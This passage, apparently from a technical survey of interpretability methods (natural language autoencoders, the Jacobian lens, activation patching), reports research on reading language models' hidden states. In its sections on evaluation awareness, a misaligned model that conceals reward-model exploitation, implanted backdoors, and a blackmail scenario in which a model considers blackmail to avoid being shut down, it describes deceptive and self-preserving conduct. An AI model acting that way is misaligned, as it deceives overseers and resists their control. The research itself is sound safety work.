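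The second stage uses reinforcement learning on hidden states, without summaries. The verbaliser samples descriptions, and training makes it more likely to produce those that let the reconstructor get closer to $h$. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting far from where it started. The FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the NLAs in the study, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. Raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 large GPUs.

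The main evaluations, on three Claude models, used hidden states from two-thirds of the way up. One example is the state at the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," in a request for a rhyming couplet. The description of Claude Opus 4.6's state there mentions a humorous poem about an animal and correctly predicts that the next line will end in "rabbit". But it also quotes phrases that aren't in the prompt, such as "Wearing my white jacket". The researchers also edited such descriptions to steer the model, which the section on whether models use these states covers.

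The four methods differ in what they learn from and in what can expose a wrong answer:

| Method | Trained on | What one can check the output against |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | Nothing, if the same model receives the state | Known facts about the words in the text |
| LatentQA | Questions about instructions to an assistant | The instruction |
| Activation oracles | The same, plus yes-or-no tasks and neighboring tokens | Labels, the neighboring tokens, or a secret that someone trained into the model |
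| Natural language autoencoders | Summaries at first, then only hidden states | The hidden state, by rebuilding it, and the text |

### What it means to rebuild a vector

An FVE of 0.7 means that a page or less of English captures most of what distinguishes one hidden state from another. This is remarkable because nobody designed these vectors to be expressible in words. The result also passes the size test, because the NLA works from one layer at one position.

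The FVE measures how much of the vector the description captures, but we want to know how much of the text's content is in the vector. If the vector held only the text's topic, a description of that topic could reconstruct the vector perfectly, and the FVE would be 1 even though the full thought was missing.

A verbaliser could also achieve a high FVE by copying out the text instead of interpreting the state. Because the reconstructor is a truncated copy of the target model, it could compute the state almost exactly from the full text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rule out complete copying by training on states from texts longer than the maximum description length. Partial copying is still possible, and their descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the text.

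*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), a follow-up on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, shows more clearly how far partial copying could go. A reconstructor trained on only the last 12 tokens of the text got a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.64, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) that received the states of 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8. Most of the variance that the NLA explained is therefore available from a short phrase. For a thought vector, the relevant figure is how much FVE a description adds to such a phrase, which is roughly 0.16 here.

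The NLAs in the main study miss 20% to 40% of the variance. Some of this is probably exact wording, since every prompt has its own last hidden state but a description such as "a Korean court chronicle" fits many prompts. Some may be due to imperfect training, since the FVE was still rising, or to chance, since the verbaliser samples its words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also consider that the model may be unable to put part of the state into words. In their example, a model with an implanted backdoor might be unable to name the trigger even though other tools can detect it.

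The missing part could also include the most important part of the thought, because a detail can be essential to the meaning while accounting for little of the variance. Suppose that whether Maria was told about the train accounts for 0.1% of the variance in the hidden states. A description that gets this wrong lowers the verbaliser's FVE by only about 0.001, but it reverses the meaning of the sentence. The same applies to who saved whom, if a state carries the roles in a few of its thousands of directions.

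*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an NLA trained on one model still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss of FVE. But fine-tuning can also plant a secret in a model, so a large change in behavior may barely affect this score. The paper also reports that NLAs handle word analogies compositionally, which at least suggests that directions in the vector correspond to parts of the description.

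The warm start also affects what the descriptions cover. Opus 4.5 had to list features that help predict the next token, so its summaries contain genre, style, expected words and unfinished phrases. NLA descriptions keep this format. They don't usually paraphrase the passage, and it isn't clear whether the vector doesn't encode what the passage says or the verbaliser wasn't trained to extract it.

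### Checking the descriptions

The verbaliser and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code, in which an odd choice of word or the order of the paragraphs carries information that no human reader would notice. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only a little, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or condensing everything to two or three sentences reduced it much more, but both rewrites take out content as well as style, so these larger drops aren't good evidence of a code.

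Readability still depends on the warm start. In early runs without it, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while the FVE went up. Even with it, the writing steadily got worse.

Another check uses sparse autoencoders, an older tool that breaks a hidden state into a sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label these directions with concepts, and the NLA descriptions generally agreed well with the labels of the active directions. This test is fairly lenient because the labels are broad and the claims in the descriptions are often specific.

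Claims about the text are the easiest to verify because they can be compared with it directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted these claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's states and judged each one, with occasional mistakes. A substantial share were false, and this share stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about themes held up more often than claims about details. For example, the description of a text about the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty got the subject right but named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. Most false claims were similarly related to the subject but wrong. Morris and colleagues found a similar pattern in text embedders, where small amounts of noise destroyed the wording but left the topic usable.

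Two signs help to sort true claims from false ones. When the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, a claim that appeared at several positions was more likely to be true. This repetition is not independent confirmation, because neighboring hidden states are similar and could cause the verbaliser to repeat the same error. Deleting a true claim also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to rely on for single texts.

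None of this tests claims about the model's own processing, which have no text to compare with, so the researchers looked for other evidence case by case. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions correctly referred to Russian long before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, but rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

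### Unspoken awareness of being evaluated

Developers test their models in invented scenarios, and a model may behave better there if it treats the scenario as a test. Recent models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to detect cases in which the hidden states reflect this suspicion but the text doesn't mention it, which they call unverbalised evaluation awareness.

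The researchers picked 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's part of each transcript, generated a description at each, and had a language model judge whether it referred to a test or benchmark. If at least one did, they counted Opus 4.6 as aware of being tested in that transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of these 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% in real use of the Claude.ai website. Two of 50 internal coding sessions also counted as aware, but both were about designing evaluations.

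We can't observe a model's belief, so there is no correct answer to compare these rates with. Instead, the researchers changed things that should affect the belief. When they rewrote test prompts to look more like real requests, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were within noise. Measured awareness rose when they added a vector for "this is a test" to the hidden states and fell when they subtracted it.

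These results show that the measure responds in the right direction. The steering result is less informative, because it mainly shows that the verbaliser can name a direction that someone has added to the state. The realism result has another possible explanation, because the judge counted phrases such as "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness. A hidden state could encode that a text looks like a benchmark question without the model treating the situation as a test, and a more realistic prompt would also remove that resemblance.

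The percentages themselves mean little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and they call the rule of one token in 50 arbitrary. Its effect is large. If descriptions mentioned a test at a rate $p$, independently at each token, the share of transcripts that count as aware would be

$$1 - (1-p)^{50}$$

This is 5% for $p$ = 0.1% and 26% for $p$ = 0.6%. A stray mention in one description out of a thousand is enough to reach 5%, so the comparison with ordinary use matters much more than the level.

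The measure can also miss awareness of being tested that is certainly there. In an evaluation where the model could blackmail an engineer, its written responses expressed suspicion of a test more often than the NLA indicated. Part of the gap arises because only 50 tokens were sampled from a response of several thousand. But even the descriptions at tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. The information evidently isn't present in a readable form at every position, even just before the model writes it down.

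### Who supplies the information?

With any of these methods, the verbaliser may infer information that the vector doesn't contain, because it is a complete language model. If a state held only "surgeon", "patient" and "saved", a good verbaliser would probably write that the surgeon saved the patient, and it would usually be right.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether Patchscopes and LatentQA convey privileged information, meaning what one can learn from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. They first used a standard benchmark with questions such as which currency a country uses. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered 64% correctly with LatentQA's training and the hidden states, and 38% with Patchscopes. The same model also scored 64% when given only the original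 text and the question. High scores on this benchmark therefore don't show that a method extracts any information beyond what is in the text.

They then trained a separate model to recover the text from the hidden states and answered the questions from the recovered text. This did about as well as LatentQA on most of the tasks. Recovery was very accurate from the states at all positions together and less accurate from the state at a single position.

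Recovering what the text said from a single vector would still count as finding a thought vector in the first of the three senses, content the model has read. The objection is more damaging when the describer answers from its own knowledge, and Li and colleagues' next experiments suggest that it often does.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a target model on biographies of invented people, so that it learned attributes such as each person's favorite food and sport. The describer had not been trained on these biographies. When the attributes were invented too, LatentQA and Patchscopes both scored zero on all six. Li and colleagues then reversed the setup, using a describer that had been trained on the biographies and a target model that hadn't. LatentQA now gave the right answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes in 24% to 50%. Some of these correct answers must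 be luck, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes gets one attempt per layer. But whether they came from luck or from the describer's training, they can't have come from the target model's states.

Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the experiment. They trained target models on 100 invented people with shuffled attributes, gave them prompts that contained only a name, and put questions about the person to an oracle that had no other information about these people. The oracle answered about 14% correctly for the open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained describer, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The additional correct answers must have come from the target's hidden states, so training on more varied questions does help describers to convey privileged information. The low scores may be partly due to the target models, which could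 answer open questions about the people more than 80% of the time but did little better than chance when the same questions asked for a yes or no. Perhaps the facts weren't firmly represented in them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbaliser could in principle infer more than the state encodes, but they have two replies. The verbaliser receives a single vector instead of the text, so they suspect it is less able to draw new conclusions than a model that can reread all of it. It also receives no question, so nothing hints at the answer a researcher is hoping for. If someone asks an oracle whether the user is Russian, "yes" may be a guess, but a description that mentions Russian unprompted is better evidence. The second reply seems stronger, because one vector can still hold enough words to guess from.

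An experiment with a deliberately misaligned model shows how hard it is to tell whether a description comes from the hidden state or from the verbaliser's own weights. Researchers trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious study of biases in reward models (the programs that score a model's answers during training), then taught it to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. According to Anthropic, an automated auditor without access to the training data uncovered this motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, and in fewer than 3% with other tools. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained the fictitious study. A state reflecting one of the biases, such as adding unnecessary chocolate to a recipe, might have been enough to make it mention the study. However, NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned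 specific biases but not reward models. If the verbaliser's weights were the only source, the layer shouldn't matter so much.

Starting the verbaliser from the unaltered model, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their oracle, would remove this ambiguity. For thoughts in general, the role-swap sentences from the section on probing would be a good test. The verbaliser would describe the states at the full stops of "The lawyer saved the author" and its three variants. A judge who sees only the descriptions would then decide who saved whom, which can't be guessed from plausibility.

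### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

Several papers since May 2026 have questioned whether a good reconstruction is evidence that a description is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes identifying a state from describing it. It cites Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions were enough to pick the right hidden state out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same states better than the descriptions did. Chalnev took the first result mainly as confirmation that the training loop works. Picking one candidate out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, which a paragraph can easily supply even if most of its claims are wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same criticism in its title.

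*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also reports that an NLA that started from implausible claims instead of sensible summaries ended up with an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the standard one. False descriptions apparently achieve almost as low a loss as true ones, as long as the reconstructor can learn what the false ones stand for.

The paraphrase and translation checks can't detect this. If a verbaliser described every French text as German and every German text as French, the reconstructor would learn the swap and the FVE wouldn't fall. Rewording or translating the description would preserve the false claim, so the FVE would barely change. But a reconstructor that had never trained with this verbaliser would reconstruct a state for the wrong language. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) includes a comparison with an independent reconstructor of this kind. It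 also measures how well reconstructions match the wrong hidden states, which gives a floor for the score, and evaluates each claim in a description separately.

Anthropic's NLAs started from sensible summaries, and their agreement with sparse features suggests that they didn't drift into a code of this kind. If so, their accuracy comes largely from the warm start rather than the reconstruction loss, which would fit the finding that the share of false claims stayed flat while the FVE roughly doubled.

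### Rewarding accuracy, and training for longer

If the loss doesn't reward truth, training can reward it directly. Bazzani and Mossing added a judge that compared each description with the text and with several sampled continuations. Using the judge throughout training made false claims rarer, mostly because the descriptions became vague, but accuracy improved substantially with little extra vagueness when they used it only for a short final phase. The judge can't assess claims about the model's internal state, so these could be as unreliable as before.

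They also have some of the best evidence that descriptions bring out information the model can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer, after removing texts that gave the answer away. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when it received NLA descriptions than when it received the text itself. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the verbaliser had been through long training and the Qwen that read the text had not. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than either from the text alone, so the information was in the input and not privileged in that sense. The result fits the third meaning of "inaccessible", in which the hidden states hold something that the model can't report when asked.

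All of the evaluations improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, descriptions became less likely to include the period of a book or a plausible method for a maths problem, even though the reconstructions kept getting better. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaces details that matter little for the reconstruction with ones that matter more. A researcher who picks the NLA with the highest FVE may therefore get descriptions that no longer include the details they are looking for.

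One of their tests was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and no change to the method improved the results much. They mention a later experiment by Karvonen and others in which NLAs and similar tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would alter a model's behavior. Hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

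Bazzani and Mossing's results also bear on whether to read one position or many. They averaged the states over windows of different widths before describing them. When models were hiding a secret word, wider windows made the word harder to recover, because it was mostly readable at the token that opens the assistant's turn. In another test, Qwen had made up a fact that it couldn't look up. The descriptions were about equally likely to reveal the fabrication at any position in the made-up text, and averaging helped until the window extended beyond that text.

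## Reading concepts the model holds but does not say

A natural language autoencoder can invent details because a language model writes its descriptions. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, leaves less room for invention because it multiplies a hidden state by a fixed matrix and returns a ranked list of single tokens, often whole words, that the state makes the model more likely to output. Wes Gurnee, Jack Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers presented it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens is the refined logit lens that returned "halfway" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five.

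The researchers found that Claude models use a small, changing set of these words in reasoning that they never write down. But the words don't form a sentence, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the hidden states.

### From a small change to a word

Suppose we add a small vector $\delta$ to the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later positions. It therefore alters the last layer's state at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. If $\delta$ is small, the effect is nearly linear:

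$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The matrix of derivatives is the Jacobian. Multiplying the result by the unembedding $W_U$ shows roughly how the change affects every token's score at position $t'$.

The researchers averaged the Jacobian over all starting positions, all later positions and 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. This gives one matrix per layer:

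$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, this would be the ordinary logit lens.

Averaging the Jacobian across texts keeps a representation's general tendency to make the model say a particular word, and mostly cancels the effects specific to each text. For example, given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model represents a spider somewhere in its hidden states. Strengthening that representation makes "8" more likely, so a Jacobian from this prompt alone would link it to "8". In other texts, the same representation would affect other words, depending on the subject. But in all these texts, strengthening it makes the model more likely to say "spider",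 either immediately or later.

The tuned lens, an older method, instead trains a linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output. It tends to skip to the answer. When the model answered one question with "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". In tests on six sets of prompts with a known unspoken step, the J-lens recovered that step more reliably than the tuned lens or the logit lens on every set. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but that isn't a drawback for finding content the model doesn't write.

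In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens gave "nine" and, at later layers, "seven", neither of which was in the sentence. When the task was to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" ranked first. This example is weaker, because mentioning a topic in the prompt made it appear in the readout almost as often as telling the model to think about it.

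### Sparse combinations of words

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction in the hidden state that corresponds to one token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions usually span the whole space, and one could write any hidden state as a combination of enough of them. To separate the readable part from the rest, the researchers allow only a few directions, with no negative weights. If $v_i$ is the direction for token $i$, the J-space at a layer is

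$$\mathcal{J}_k = \left\{\sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i \;:\; |S| = k,\; c_i \ge 0 \right\}$$

where $k$ is usually at most 25. The point in this set nearest to a hidden state is the state's J-space component. The J-space isn't a subspace in the usual sense, because the sum of two points that use 25 words each may need 50.

To estimate how many words are active at once, the researchers added directions until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. The median count was about 25 in the middle layers. Together these directions explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

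Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the J-space holds a few dozen concepts. The number of separate ideas is much smaller. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which list words were among the lens's top 25. With unrelated words, about six of those read so far appeared somewhere in the middle layers, but only one or two at any single layer. With a list of animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read only the first few. The model was evidently representing the category rather than 80 separate animals, and the lens shows that category as many animal names. When an animal list switched to colors, the first color displaced most of the animals.

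One or two unrelated ideas per layer is very little for a thought such as "Nobody told Maria the train was late". The parts of a sentence usually belong to one scene, so more of them may fit together than words from a random list. But another experiment suggests that content is divided between positions. When Sonnet 4.5 had to think about a topic and do a calculation while copying, the topic was present at only 9% of the tokens where the calculated answer was, against 29% expected by chance. In one case where the topic was fruit, fruit words were present at "ook" in "crookedly" and the answer at the following "on". Two topics without a calculation shared tokens about as often as expected by chance.

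### A band of middle layers

The J-space has meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers show the next token. Within this range, the top words tend to stay the same across neighboring positions, so they reflect the passage more than individual tokens.

The early layers may only look empty because of a fault in the lens, since the averaged Jacobian has to bridge more layers from there. To check, the researchers looked for the same boundary without the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state changed gradually with the mixture. From about 38% depth, it stayed close to the state for one country and then switched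 abruptly to the other. Something in the model therefore changes at that depth, although this doesn't prove that the earlier layers contain nothing the model could put into words.

### Swapping spider for ant

To test whether the model uses these words, the researchers exchanged one for another inside the hidden state. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the directions for the source word and the target word, $V^\dagger$ its pseudoinverse, and $\sigma$ the operation that swaps two numbers. Then

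$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The first step measures how strongly each word is present, and the second swaps the two amounts and leaves everything orthogonal to the two directions unchanged. Replacing "spider" with "ant" at all positions changed the answer about legs from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unspoken step of this kind, the swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

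Swapping the intermediate word, such as "spider", took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, such as "8", by a median of about 17%. This suggests that the model uses the animal to compute the number of legs, and that the first swap does not simply insert a new answer through a trace of "8" in the direction for "spider".

The researchers then tested whether the small readable part matters more than the rest. They built a vector for each unspoken concept without using the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied the concept in different ways and subtracting the overall average. Only about 10% to 15% of this vector's variance lay in the J-space. Across 90 questions, swapping only this part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%. That second rate dropped to 6% when they also held the concept's J-space coordinates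 at their original values, so the remainder apparently had its effect mainly by changing the words in the J-space at later layers.

This passes the use test for single concepts, and the measurements show that a small share of the variance can largely determine the answer.

The model can also use one word for several purposes. The same swap of "France" for "China" made Sonnet 4.5 give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the new answer ranked first in 76, or in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of the 48 with numbers. The number words were only weakly present before the swap, so the model may compute with small numbers elsewhere, or represent them in directions that don't match the number words.

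Words that the model plans to write can also be read and swapped. After "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the readout at the start of that line included "fight". Swapping it for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model was using the planned rhyme to choose earlier words.

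### The task affects which words are there

The contents of the J-space depend on the model's task as well as the text, whereas a thought vector should follow what the text expresses regardless of the task. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read the same passage after one of two questions. When asked for the next word, the model correctly chose an adjective, but "adjective" appeared nowhere in the readout. When the model was asked what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. Knowledge that affects the output can therefore stay outside the J-space until a task calls for it.

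The same was true of line lengths. Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with line breaks in roughly the right places, which requires tracking the number of characters per line, but a number appeared in the readout only when the researchers asked for the line length. In that case, swapping numbers in the forties for the corresponding ones in the sixties changed the reported length from 46 to 65. The same swap didn't move the line breaks when the model was only continuing the text.

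A word can also be in the J-space without the current task depending on it. For eight passages, the researchers replaced the name of the passage's language in the J-space with another, such as "Spanish" with "French". Sonnet 4.5 then named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had been in the readout both when the model answered these questions and when it continued the passage.

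These results make the third sense of "inaccessible", that the model can't report something when asked, more concrete. The model may be able to use content outside the J-space for prediction but not report it. Some direct evidence comes from prompts that asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers split the vectors for such concepts into a J-space part, which held a median of 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder, then scaled both to the same size. Swapping along the J-space part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The 59% isn't very surprising, because the researchers had selected the J-space directions for their effect on what the model says. The 5% is more informative, because the remainder could have affected the report by another route.

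### What the model loses without it

The researchers also suppressed the J-space as a whole. They removed the hidden state's component along the ten strongest word directions at each position, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid simply blocking its answer.

With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage, but it fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it could read the intermediate results from its own text.

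Summarising and translating both depend on the content of a whole text, so the J-space must help the model handle that content. But the content may not be stored there. For example, the model might need the word "train" in the J-space to fetch the details from earlier positions by attention. Removing ten directions also removes anything else the model encodes along them.

### Can a set of words say who bit whom?

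The researchers acknowledge that the J-lens is limited by the role-binding problem. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that these concepts are present but not how they relate. The researchers think the model may well combine the concepts into relations or assign them roles in a way that the J-lens can't show.

The difficulty isn't a lack of room. The number of ways to choose 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, ignoring their order, corresponds to

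$$\log_2 \binom{100{,}000}{25} \approx 332 \text{ bits}$$

which happens to be about as much as a sequence of 20 tokens takes. In principle, each set of words could stand for a different sentence. But that would be a code, and the readout would no longer be readable, because "train" might mean something that has nothing to do with trains. If the words keep their ordinary meanings, many of them are also near-synonyms, so the set carries far less than 332 bits.

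Ordinary words could still express the roles in other ways. The readout might include "victim" at the position of the one bitten, or the weights $c_i$ might be larger for the biter. The J-space can also hold the answer to one question at a time. In a game where Sonnet 4.5 had to decide whether to repeat its last choice or switch, the prompt mentioned both strategies, but only words for the appropriate one were prominent in the readout. If asked who was bitten, the model would probably have the right participant in its J-space just before answering. That would show that it can work out the roles, but it wouldn't show that it had stored them in the J-space while reading.

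The role-swap test from the section on probing could settle this. For "The lawyer saved the author" and its three variants, one would split the state at the full stop into its J-space component and the remainder, then train the same linear reader on each part. If only the reader of the remainder succeeds, the roles are in the state but not in its readable words. If both fail, the state probably doesn't hold the roles in a linearly readable form, although they could be at another position or layer.

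### From words to phrases

The J-lens also has trouble with concepts that take more than one token. "Photosynthesis" may appear only as "phot", and "blackmail" as "black".

To get around this, the researchers built a *template lens* for about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The average hidden state at the end of these passages, $\mu_w$, gives the word's direction:

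$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the states over all passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. If the states were Gaussian and alone determined the word's probability, this would approximate the average gradient that the J-lens uses. On 126 questions with an unspoken concept of one to four tokens, the template lens worked about equally well at all lengths, while the J-lens got much worse as the concept got longer. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the nationality that the model gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. However, the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

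The *oracle lens* produces phrases that nobody listed beforehand. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Haiku 4.5 to convert phrases into vectors like those of the template lens, and froze it. They then trained a second model to propose phrases whose vectors approximate the hidden state when summed with non-negative weights. With ten phrases of four tokens each, the sum explained an average of 31% of the variance after whitening. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 60% to 80% for natural language autoencoders, because whitening gives low-variance directions as much weight as the others.

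The phrases can express relations that single words can't. In a test scenario where an assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and" at an ordinary word in the sign-off of an email. One 16-token phrase, produced from a single hidden state, was close to a complete thought: "blackmail or expose his personal life to make him change his behavior".

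At most positions, the phrases read like predictions of the coming text. At full stops, line breaks and the ends of messages, they often read like comments on the situation. At the timestamp of an email announcing that the assistant would be wiped, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the model continued from the same point, it wrote only the expected text, such as "2 hours ago". If this pattern holds more widely, these positions are good places to look for thoughts that the model doesn't write.

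These are examples, and a language model wrote the phrases. The researchers suspect that the oracle lens confabulates less than a natural language autoencoder because the lens's frozen reconstructor can't adapt to false descriptions. That is plausible, but the model that proposes the phrases could still guess how "blackmail", "executive" and "affair" fit together.

Researchers can also use the J-lens to check the autoencoder's written descriptions. When Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka. The J-lens, applied at the same layer, gave no specifically Russian words at those early positions. The information may lie outside the J-space, or the autoencoder may have inferred it. The two methods agreed better on evaluation awareness. A simple score based on "fictional" and "simulation" in the J-lens readout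 was higher at a position the autoencoder method had flagged than at an unflagged one 85% of the time.

### Commentaries and a replication

The researchers took the idea of a workspace from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processes and a limited shared channel that makes selected information available to all of them. They use it to explain access, meaning which information the system can report and reason with, and take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

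Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the brain version of the theory, responded to the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They see several close parallels, including limited capacity and the use of the same content for many tasks. They wrote the commentary while exchanging ideas with Lindsey, and their questions prompted some of the experiments.

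Their main reservation was about ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the brain's workspace. They had asked for tests with ambiguous inputs and competing tasks, and the experiments with mixed country names and silent arithmetic provide some of that evidence. They still find it unclear whether the model's limits resemble human ones. They also argue that the count of 25 concepts is probably too high, because several words can describe aspects of one object or scene. They suggest thinking of the J-space as a single "state of mind" or context.

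Dehaene and Naccache also point out that the readout scores are "spiky", meaning a few words score much higher than the rest. They would expect this from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols, and they think human conscious thought depends on symbols and a grammar for combining them. The J-space results provide evidence for something like the symbols, but the J-lens can't show whether the model has a grammar, which it would need to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

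Their text is one of three in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long wrote another. Butlin and Long also led a widely cited survey of how theories of consciousness might apply to AI. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote the third, which includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public). The replication matters because the main experiments used Claude models, whose hidden states outsiders can't inspect.

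Even in the Claude models, some readouts make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these are noise or content they fail to recognise. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space or how the J-space changes with model size, and they can't predict which tasks will need it. Anthropic has released code for the lens, so other groups can study these questions and run the role-swap test on open models.

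## Testing whether the model uses what was found

Experiments that change hidden states and observe the output have shown that one vector can carry a simple instruction or a planned rhyme. There is much less evidence that one vector can carry the content of a whole sentence.

### Why a readable vector may be idle

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares probing to reading ripples in a pond. If someone throws block letters into the water, good enough equipment might recover the word they spell from the ripples. It wouldn't follow that the pond represents the word or uses it.

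A transformer's residual stream can contain information that later layers don't use, because nothing forces them to remove it. Suppose that two numbers in a hidden state are both +1 when a bill failed and −1 when it passed, but the later layers respond only to the first. A probe on the second number would be 100% accurate, and no amount of extra test data would show that the later layers ignore it. Changing the second number would show this, because the output would stay the same.

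### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching takes three runs of the model. Kulumba and colleagues used it on a model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor, a phrase of three Latin words that makes the model continue English text in French. The clean run contains the phrase. The corrupted run has noise in place of the phrase's token embeddings, so the model continues in English. The third run repeats the corrupted one, except that one hidden state comes from the clean run. If $D$ is the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones, the effect of the patch is

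$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%$$

If $D$ is 6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, the patched state restored 60% of the effect.

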